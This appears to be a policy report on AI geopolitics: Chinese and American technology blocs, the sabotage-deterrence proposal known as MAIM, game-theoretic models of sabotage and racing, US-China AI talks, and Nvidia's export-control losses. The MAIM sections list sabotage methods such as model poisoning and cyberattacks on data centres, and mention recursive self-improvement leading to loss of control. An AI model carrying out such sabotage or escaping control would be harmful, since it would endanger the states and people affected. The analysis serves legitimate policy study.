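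Chips would be hard for the bloc to share. Huawei cannot meet demand in China, so a chip it ships to Tehran is one that a laboratory in Hangzhou cannot use. China can share open-weight models with all its partners at almost no cost, but the rest of the world gets them too, so they do not reward loyalty. An alliance normally needs some benefits that its members can keep from outsiders. In AI, the main benefits of this kind that China could offer would be chips, which are in short supply, and access to its closed models, which partners would hesitate to rely on.

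Allies have fallen out over a decisive technology before. American and British scientists built the atomic bomb together, and then the US Congress ended the sharing with the McMahon Act of 1946. Britain built its own bomb by 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958. The Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb in 1957, refused to deliver it in 1959 and withdrew its technical advisers the next year. China tested a bomb in 1964. In both cases the stronger ally decided the technology was too important to share, and the weaker one spent heavily to make it alone. An AI system that offered a decisive military advantage would give the bloc's strongest member even more reason to keep it to itself, and the other members reason to fear it.

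### Russia, China, Iran and North Korea

American officials often group China, Russia, Iran and North Korea together, but no treaty binds all four. Russia and North Korea have a mutual defence pact from 2024, and China and North Korea have an older one. Russia's 2025 partnership treaty with Iran doesn't oblige either country to defend the other. Most of the cooperation among the four is between pairs of countries, each trading something the other lacks.

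Russia's war in Ukraine shows how a state that shares technology with a partner can lose leverage over it. Iran gave Russia its Shahed attack drones and the means to produce them. Russia now makes them in large numbers at home, with its own modifications, and needs Iran much less. A Chinese official deciding whether to give Moscow a model that is good at cyber operations could conclude that sharing it would make Russia less dependent on China.

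Russia's Ministry of Economic Development divides the world into leaders (the United States and China), countries with their own AI that are trying to catch up, and consumers that follow a leader. It puts Russia in the middle group, with India, South Korea, Japan and the EU countries, and places South-East Asia, Africa and South America among the consumers. Building the Russian state on Chinese models would put Russia among the consumers too. Sytnik advises Moscow to treat WAICO as one line of cooperation among several and to keep talking to other leading countries.

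In November a UN committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. It calls for wider access for developing countries and warns against a monopoly by a handful of companies and states. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored it, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China did not, though it makes the same arguments. A Chinese resolution on AI cooperation had the support of 140 states in July 2024, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The two texts differ, so the votes are only roughly comparable, but China can probably win over more developing countries without Russia's name on the proposal.

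Iran wants things that WAICO does not supply. An Iranian diplomat asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models at a meeting in Beijing, which the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes as WAICO's first summit. In return, an Iranian official offered skilled people, theoretical knowledge and places to apply the technology. The diplomat also called for action against military AI, citing American and Israeli use of it in the war against Iran, but the agreement does not cover military uses. Iran would presumably like help with its own defences, but China buys oil from Iran's Gulf neighbours and sells to them, so it has little reason to take sides between them and Iran.

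North Korea could offer experienced hackers and some knowledge of modern war gained by its troops in Russia. But it would also be the riskiest partner for China to trust with a powerful model. Its hackers have stolen cryptocurrency on a large scale, and better tools would help them steal from anyone, including Chinese firms. Chinese leaders also do not want a nuclear-armed neighbour to become more confident.

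China's partners worry that Beijing could make a deal without them. Washington and Beijing announced an AI dialogue in late September. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* describes the dialogue as a pragmatic attempt to put guardrails on their technology contest. Sytnik asks whether China might end up using WAICO as an argument in its bargaining with the United States. If American chip controls were negotiable, a Chinese government might well reduce its support for Iran or Russia in exchange for looser controls.

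### BRICS and its neighbours

BRICS began as a group of large emerging economies and now has 11 members. Seven have signed the WAICO agreement: China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Iran. India, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have not. The absence of India and the Emirates matters most because both belong to Pax Silica.

At their Delhi summit in September, the BRICS leaders agreed on a training platform, a network of incubators, an innovation fund and a research repository. Their declaration welcomed Shanghai's annual AI conference but did not mention WAICO, which China had founded the day before the conference opened. India has hosted its own AI summit and wants to speak for developing countries itself. It also has a border dispute with China, and soldiers from both sides died at the border in 2020. Sytnik thinks that India might join WAICO if it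 proved truly multilateral, and that the question could come up when China chairs BRICS in 2027.

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group of mostly Asian states, comes closer to a common front. Belarus, China, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan issued a declaration on AI cooperation, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, and all nine have signed the WAICO agreement. India, the organisation's tenth member, is on neither list. These nine are probably the most cohesive part of a potential Chinese-led bloc, yet Kazakhstan is also in Pax Silica.

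### CoCom and Comecon

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom began work around 1950 and lasted until 1994, although it rested on no treaty. Its members made decisions unanimously, and each government enforced them under its own law. A non-binding arrangement like Pax Silica can therefore survive for decades, at least when its members see the same enemy and depend on the same protector.

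CoCom's members still quarrelled and cheated. In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, which threatened to end American aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the communist states, but presidents repeatedly made exceptions for allies. In 1957 Britain abandoned the extra controls on trade with China, and others followed. During the 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg turned out to have sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The American threat to expel hedging states from Pax Silica resembles the Battle Act, and the Kazakh government may expect a similar exception.

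Comecon, the economic organisation of the Soviet bloc, attempted something harder than CoCom, because its members had to build a technology together rather than just refrain from selling. In 1969 the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland agreed to develop a common family of mainframe computers, known as the Unified System or Ryad. They copied the design of IBM's System/360 so that they could run IBM's software, and they divided the work, with Bulgaria, for example, specialising in disk and tape storage.

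The programme gave its members thousands of broadly compatible machines, which most of them could not have developed alone. But IBM announced the successor to the System/360 in 1970, before the first Ryad computers were ready, and the bloc remained behind. Some members also made computers outside the programme. Romania built them under a French licence, and Poland kept building its Odra machines, which could run British software. Several governments turned to Western suppliers because they offered better technology than the bloc did.

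China is in a much stronger position than the Soviet Union was. Its AI models trail the American ones by months, and many foreign users prefer them because they are cheaper. Its weakness in chips is more like Comecon's. If a bloc had to run its AI on scarce, slower Huawei hardware, every member would have a reason to buy from Nvidia on the side.

### How a bloc could form anyway

Countries could drift into a Chinese-led bloc without pooling anything, because Chinese technology is cheap, Chinese money pays for the power lines and data centres, and officials and engineers have trained on Chinese systems. Technical standards would follow from the equipment. On this view, WAICO's lack of binding duties is an advantage, since a government that gives nothing up has little reason to stay out. The Business Times similarly argues that the organisation needs no authority to influence how the world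 uses AI.

There is some evidence of such a drift. The chief executive of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, said in August that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads, The Next Web reported. AidData, a US research group, has found Chinese state grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana, Bangladesh, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya are among the largest recipients. Recent Pew Research Center surveys also show people in middle-income countries becoming more positive about China's role in AI and its regulation, according to The Korea Times.

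These figures do not measure allegiance. The 41 per cent is a share of downloads, many of them by automated programs and developers in rich countries, and it does not show how many people use the models. An American start-up can download Qwen without joining a Chinese bloc. AidData's category is also broad, because a project that enables AI can be ordinary infrastructure. As the Saudi case shows, a country can adopt a Chinese model while buying American chips.

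American pressure could do more to hold the bloc together than Chinese generosity. When the draft letter became public, the China analyst Rui Ma argued that the world sees one side using supply chains as a weapon while the other promotes open technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Korea Times that Beijing has to court third countries because it lacks Washington's network of allies, which gives "swing countries" some power over both. Russia's resolution won 79 votes, twice the number of WAICO members. Most of the governments that voted for it have little to do with Russia's war or the sanctions on Iran, but they share an objection to depending on a few foreign companies and governments.

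The model gives the same result for poorer countries. Suppose Washington offers a country 2 and Beijing offers it 5. The country would lose only 2 if expelled from the American group, so it would choose China if the Americans forced it to choose. Togo and Tanzania may well be in this position. A strict American policy could therefore keep rich hedgers, such as Singapore, but push poorer countries into a group they had no particular wish to join. Washington could avoid this by offering them more, in chips, credit or training, though this would cost money, unlike sending a letter.

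A bloc that formed in this way would follow China's lead because its members had few alternatives. It would give Beijing votes, markets and influence over standards sooner than any new capability. The bloc could become more disciplined if Huawei's output grew enough for China to export advanced chips in large numbers. Beijing could then threaten to withhold these scarce chips from partners that also dealt with Washington.

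## What would other powers do before one bloc's lead became secure?

Most governments could live with a bloc that grew slowly, through cheap models and Chinese-built power lines. A sudden jump in its AI abilities would be harder to tolerate, because other states might have only months to respond. If one country were a year away from AI that would let it dominate the others for good, its leaders could promise to use it peacefully, and even mean it, but nobody could hold them to the promise afterwards. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A rival that is strong today but expects to be helpless next year therefore has a reason to act now, even if a bargain would leave both sides better off than a fight.

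Fear of this kind does not always lead to an attack. In 1963 and 1964 American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities before its first test and sounded out Moscow, but the United States did not strike. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger and better-hidden programme. RAND's *Mushroom Cloud Computing* scenario, in which China turns to military escalation, applies the same reasoning to AI.

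### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed managing this danger through deterrence. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that seeks sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that no government will seek such control if it knows its rivals would sabotage the project. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

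Unlike nuclear deterrence, which rests on retaliation after an attack, MAIM would disrupt a project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The sabotage could escalate in steps, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, the poisoning of models and, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might make governments restrain their own developers.

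The case for MAIM and the dominance doctrine both assume that AI systems will take over all the research on their successors, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had objected that the United States and China are only months apart, so neither could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. They also think a recursion is a likely way to lose control of the technology, which would give even the leader's allies a reason to object.

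Hendrycks and Khoja believe that states could already carry out threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a company cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Because Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on this vulnerability continuing, Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 similarly limited defences so that each superpower remained exposed to the other's missiles.

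### Objections and replies

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the most practical objection, arguing that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than MAIM's proponents admit. A satellite can photograph a data centre and estimate how much power it draws, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or to design a new model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. This would help a great deal, but it requires rivals to admit inspectors. Until they do, each government has to rely on spies.

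Critics also doubt that governments could agree on a red line. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has an obvious one, a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the American AI safety institute MIRI, calls the proposed lines for AI unclear and impossible to monitor. David Abecassis adds that a recursion, in which AI takes over AI research, might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line, since no country has taken down the American power grid even though Washington has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a military response. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone notices a blackout, whereas a company could gradually hand its research over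 to AI and its own government might be slow to find out.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival wrecks it, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 50 to the racing country and sabotage works 40 per cent of the time. The country still expects to gain 30 (0.6 × 50) before costs, compared with nothing if it stops. The threat deters it only if the money, extra security and any wider conflict together cost it more than 30. One of the RAND critics later wrote, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that neither country could do enough damage to the other's AI without using nuclear weapons.

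Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a determined government might race anyway. They expect the threat would still slow it, because it would have to spend on protection and might avoid the methods that most alarm its rivals. A government that ignored demands for openness would also reveal its intentions.

Dispersal would also make sabotage harder, since sabotage works best against a single training run on a single site. During recursive self-improvement, copies of a model would do much of the work by running experiments, and a company could spread those copies among many buildings. By Epoch AI's estimates, even Colossus 2, the largest site, has less than a tenth of the combined computing capacity owned by the five biggest American cloud companies. Much of the capacity that Chinese companies rent is in Malaysia and Singapore, so an American attack on it would hit a country outside the dispute.

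Rehman and colleagues also fear escalation, especially if a government attacks too early because of bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on a ladder of responses in advance, so that a small disruption works as a warning. But they also argue that MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked it. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because a warning is of little use if the victim thinks its software failed or blames the wrong country.

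### When sabotage pays

Suppose a government expects a loss L if a rival's project succeeds, sabotage has a probability p of preventing that success, and the rival's retaliation would cause a loss R. In this simple model, sabotage is worthwhile if p × L is greater than R. For example, a 0.4 chance of averting a loss of 50 has an expected benefit of 20, so sabotage is worthwhile if retaliation would cause a loss of 15, but not if it would cause a loss of 25.

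This assumes the government knows the rival is making a bid for dominance. If it is unsure, it has to multiply the benefit by b, the probability that the bid is real. The harm from retaliation stays the same, because the rival will retaliate whether or not the suspicion was justified.

| Chance that the bid is real (b) | Expected benefit | Net value if retaliation costs 15 | Net value if retaliation costs 25 |
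|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | +5 | −5 |
| 75% | 15 | 0 | −10 |
| 50% | 10 | −5 | −15 |

Poor information thus makes a careful government more reluctant to attack. At a retaliation cost of 15, it should hold back unless it is more than 75 per cent sure. This restraint disappears if the feared loss is very large. A government that put the loss at 500, because it thought its survival was at stake, would attack even if it were only 10 per cent sure, since 0.1 × 0.4 × 500 is again 20.

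A government can also be pushed to act on weak evidence if waiting would make sabotage less likely to succeed. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure that a rival's project is a threat, expects to gain 20 by attacking a real threat, and would lose 15 to retaliation. Attacking now is worth 1 (0.8 × 20 − 15). If it could wait for proof and still have a 0.4 chance of success, waiting would be worth 4 (0.8 × 5), because it would never attack an innocent rival. But if the rival's defences improved and the chance fell to 0.3, even an attack on a proven threat would only break even, so waiting would be worth nothing. The government would do better to attack at once, with a one in five chance that the project posed no threat. Inspections therefore help only if they produce an answer while sabotage is still likely enough to succeed.

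Secrecy also changes the result. If the victim had only an even chance of identifying the attacker, the attacker's expected loss from retaliation would fall from 25 to 12.5, and sabotage would be worthwhile after all. Karl Mueller raises this problem of attribution in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by RAND and Perry World House. He writes that an attack on AI development can be averted by protecting the project, threatening to punish the attacker, or offering rewards for leaving it alone. Covert sabotage weakens the threat of punishment because the victim may not know whom to punish.

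### How large is the loss?

The whole calculation is sensitive to L, which experts disagree about more than anything else in it. In the same collection, James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist known for his work on commitment problems, argues that AGI will not end nuclear states' mutual vulnerability. To disarm a nuclear opponent, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons on the first attempt, without a realistic test beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon worries more that AGI could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

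If Fearon is right, a nuclear state has less to lose from falling behind. If that loss were 30, sabotage would be worth only 12 even to a government certain of the rival's plans, which is less than the harm of 15 from retaliation. Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe, so a president who wrongly thinks the rival is about to neutralise his deterrent may still attack. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), Erica Lonergan, a specialist in cyber conflict, treats MAIM itself as an example of the hype about AI and deterrence. Such hype could raise the loss (L) that leaders expect from falling behind.

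Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what anybody else has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, expects speed to make companies and governments neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which competition tends to reduce. A fast, secret race would shorten the uncertain period but leave leaders less time to check their suspicions.

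In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose reducing the potential loss directly. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. An attack on American AI would then be less likely to succeed, and falling behind for a while would be less frightening. Their advice conflicts with MAIM, because a resilient industry is harder for rivals to sabotage. A Chinese planner might see the same measures as preparation for a protected bid for dominance.

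### Six runs of a crisis

RAND's *Two Moonshots* exercise offers some evidence on how American advisers might reason in a crisis. Predd and colleagues ran it six times, with a simulated national security adviser leading each discussion. The players first heard from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. A leading American AI company then asked for direct government support, saying it had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI. The players had to recommend a course of action to the president.

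They could not easily tell whether either claim was true. They wanted the government to have people who could quickly judge whether AGI would give a lasting advantage, and they debated how American security would suffer if China developed AGI first. To help American companies, they often proposed capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving the laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

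Players were willing to accept more risk if they believed the first mover would gain a large advantage. They then took more seriously the options that could speed up American AI but make relations with China less stable. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up their own country's. Those most concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

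Six discussions among Americans cannot show how Chinese leaders would respond, and the players knew that no real war could follow from their advice. The scenario also ignores the fact that China could not spend the $200 billion on chips that Washington forbids it to buy and Huawei cannot yet make. Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter of 2026 was more than half that amount. A real announcement of this size would therefore be poor evidence that AGI was a year away, and the players' demand for technical expertise seems well founded.

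### Four phases

Stokes, in the CNAS report on superpowers and AGI, divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. Sabotage is probably most tempting when one country is on the cusp, because its rival can still stop it from getting there. Once a country has AGI, its rival is more likely to try to steal or copy it. If both have it, they may settle into something like the nuclear stalemate that Fearon describes.

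Stokes warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. Washington could then believe that both sides were still pursuing AGI while Beijing believed that an American company was close to building it. He recommends tracking the inputs to AGI development and the performance of leading systems. He also wants American officials to rehearse a decision to block a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to do it. This is ordinary military planning, but because the recommendation is public, it gives Chinese officials some reason to protect their projects sooner.

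Countries other than the two leaders may reach a different conclusion. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which argues for MAIM, notes that Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting the technology first. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country like Russia, with a weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Russia has less to protect than China, because retaliation against its AI projects would do it little harm.

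### Why both sides race

RAND researchers have also modelled the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced than if both did. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

| Payoff to one country | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4 | 1 |

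A country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races too. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Now suppose that racing risks catastrophe, and that each country that races imposes an expected loss of d on both. Racing against a country that holds back yields 4 − d, racing against another racer yields 1 − 2d, and holding back against a racer yields −d. If d is greater than 1, holding back is better whatever the other country does. But both countries will hold back only if both governments believe that d is greater than 1. If Washington puts d at 2 and Beijing puts it at 0.5, Beijing will race whatever Washington does. This helps to explain the conclusion of RAND's 2025 study that incentives will favour acceleration until the two sides can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

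*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models rival countries choosing between cooperation and sabotage. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, yet each country's best strategy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because in textbook games it can support cooperation by letting players punish cheating in the next round. But a country may not fear punishment if it expects a breakthrough to end the contest first. Root finds conditions for cooperation only when he includes risks that accumulate and threaten both sides, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous AI.

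These models greatly simplify the choice. Real governments can race in some areas and cooperate in others, and they don't fully control their companies. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe build on this in the Perry World House collection. They think AI is poorly suited to traditional arms control because civilian and military systems are often identical and inspections would expose economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and large markets. The cartel would reduce uncertainty about military systems, but a civilian laboratory close to a recursion could still look ordinary.

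### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. At their September meeting in Washington, they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It is unclear whether it met by then.

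An incident channel could be useful when sabotage is most tempting. If a large training run failed without explanation, the government concerned could ask whether the other side was responsible before retaliating. A government that suspected a recursion could ask about that too. The answers might be lies, but an implausible denial would be informative, and the delay would give intelligence agencies time to check. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to make governments willing to accept inspections. Talks could also lead to inspections, without a data centre being damaged first.

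Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the APEC summit. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Chinese state media reported a vaguer version, in which Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding extends that principle to other major operations.

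The agreement would do little to prevent sabotage, because people would order a cyberattack on a data centre and governments might not call it a major military operation. Bessent said that the agreement did not affect the competition, and that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

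The two governments also promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but they announced no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, Washington had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. One option was to let Beijing's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled at the end of the month. The wider trade truce was due to expire in January.

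## What would a dominant Western technology firm stand to lose?

When governments use chips, metals and access rules against each other, companies bear much of the harm. A dominant Western firm could lose customers in the rival bloc and in third countries, its suppliers, its high prices, its designs, or its legal freedom to operate. Nvidia has already suffered several of these losses even though the United States still leads in AI, so a rival bloc can inflict them without taking the lead in AI.

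### The rival's home market

Nvidia's access to China depends on the American and Chinese governments, which have both closed the market to it at different times. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, puts its share of the Chinese market before the American export controls at about 95 per cent, according to AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Huang did not explain how he measured this, and he has lobbied against the controls for years. But Nvidia's Chinese competitors were small at the time.

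The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule requiring licences to sell chips above a set performance to China. Nvidia responded by selling slower versions of its best chips there. BIS extended the controls to those versions a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. Chinese companies still bought it. Most had written their AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and the H20's faster memory made it outperform Huawei's competing chips in practice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could lose up to $12 billion in revenue*.

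Nvidia's annual reports suggest that these early controls cost it little. Its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from $7.1 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022 to $17.1 billion three years later. China's share of total revenue fell from 26 to 13 per cent because sales elsewhere grew much faster.

Nvidia's share price suffered its biggest shock of those years on 27 January 2025, when it fell 17 per cent after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had been cheap to train. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss in stock-market history. The fall came from investors' fear that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, not from any lost sale. Investors changed their minds within months, and Nvidia's value passed $4 trillion that July.

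In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 too. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter before the change and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and expected to miss about $8 billion of orders the following quarter, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia takes $4.5bn hit due to export restrictions*. The two shortfalls total $10.5 billion, close to the $12 billion in lost revenue that the investment bank Jefferies had forecast in 2024 if sales were banned. Nvidia's total revenue still rose from $44.1 billion in the first quarter to about $46.7 billion in the second.

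Washington then partly reversed itself. It allowed some H20 sales from August 2025, and in December, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put this into a rule in January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of that class. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express (2026), Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the buyers had to screen their own users. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips entered the United States for testing, and Washington charged a 25 per cent tariff on them at the border.

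Beijing then became the obstacle. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. In August Chinese regulators let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but buyers had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Licensed sales were less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July and $2.4 billion, or 2.2 per cent, in the quarter to October. On 17 November Colette Kress, interim chief executive until the board reinstated Huang six days later, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops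 shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Huawei has taken much of the business Nvidia has lost in China. Exame reports that the research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators going to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. That gave Nvidia 34 per cent of the market and Huawei 28 per cent.

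Nvidia's figure is hard to reconcile with its statement that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market by July. IDC's count presumably includes older stock, weaker chips and chips that arrived through resellers. Near-parity in units could also exist alongside a large gap in computing power, since an H20 and an H200 each count as one chip. The brokerage Bernstein forecast a steeper fall, to 8 per cent of the market in 2026, and the end of licensed shipments will bring the full-year figure closer to that forecast.

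Jensen Huang argues that export bans force Chinese chipmakers to improve, while sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that selling chips would itself boost China's industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Both men have commercial interests in the answer.

Beijing's behaviour in 2026 counts against Huang's argument. Chinese companies were desperate for computing power, yet Beijing blocked most of the hundreds of thousands of H200s they could have had, so by then selling would probably not have preserved Nvidia's position. The evidence against him is weaker for 2022, when Chinese alternatives were poor and Beijing let its companies buy whatever Washington allowed. Even then, China was investing heavily in its own chips and Huawei had been designing AI processors for several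 years, so Nvidia would have lost some of its 95 per cent share anyway.

### Third-country markets

A rival bloc can win customers in other countries by offering good chips at lower prices, along with loans and engineers. Huawei did this in mobile networks, taking much of the African market and large parts of the Asian market from Ericsson and Nokia. It can't yet do the same in AI chips, because it can't meet demand at home. BIS also gave Nvidia some protection in May 2025, when it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law. A data-centre owner in Jakarta or Riyadh who also needs Nvidia's chips has good reason to heed that warning.

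So far, Nvidia's losses in third countries have come mainly from American export controls that extend to Chinese customers abroad. American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but not from renting them in someone else's data centre. President Biden's last export rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have controlled sales to most of the world from 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it without enforcing it. Chip rental in South-East Asia grew quickly afterwards.

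BIS closed this gap with a rule issued on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives companies headquartered in China, or owned from there, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same rule applies to customers from Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

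ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents about a fifth of its AI computing power abroad, equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Customers that large are valuable to data centre suppliers. A House of Representatives disclosure on 19 November showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without a decision. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, the order would have been worth $28 billion.

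How much Nvidia loses depends on enforcement. The rule exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products a user sees. DayOne, the company behind the two largest rental sites in Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If BIS interprets the exemption broadly, much of this business could continue. Nvidia said on 30 November that it would apply the rule worldwide. It will also require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run software that checks where their chips are, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026).

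### What the November rule could cost

The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Jefferies forecast the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress told investors that the rule would not affect total revenue, because demand for the newest chips exceeds what Nvidia can make.

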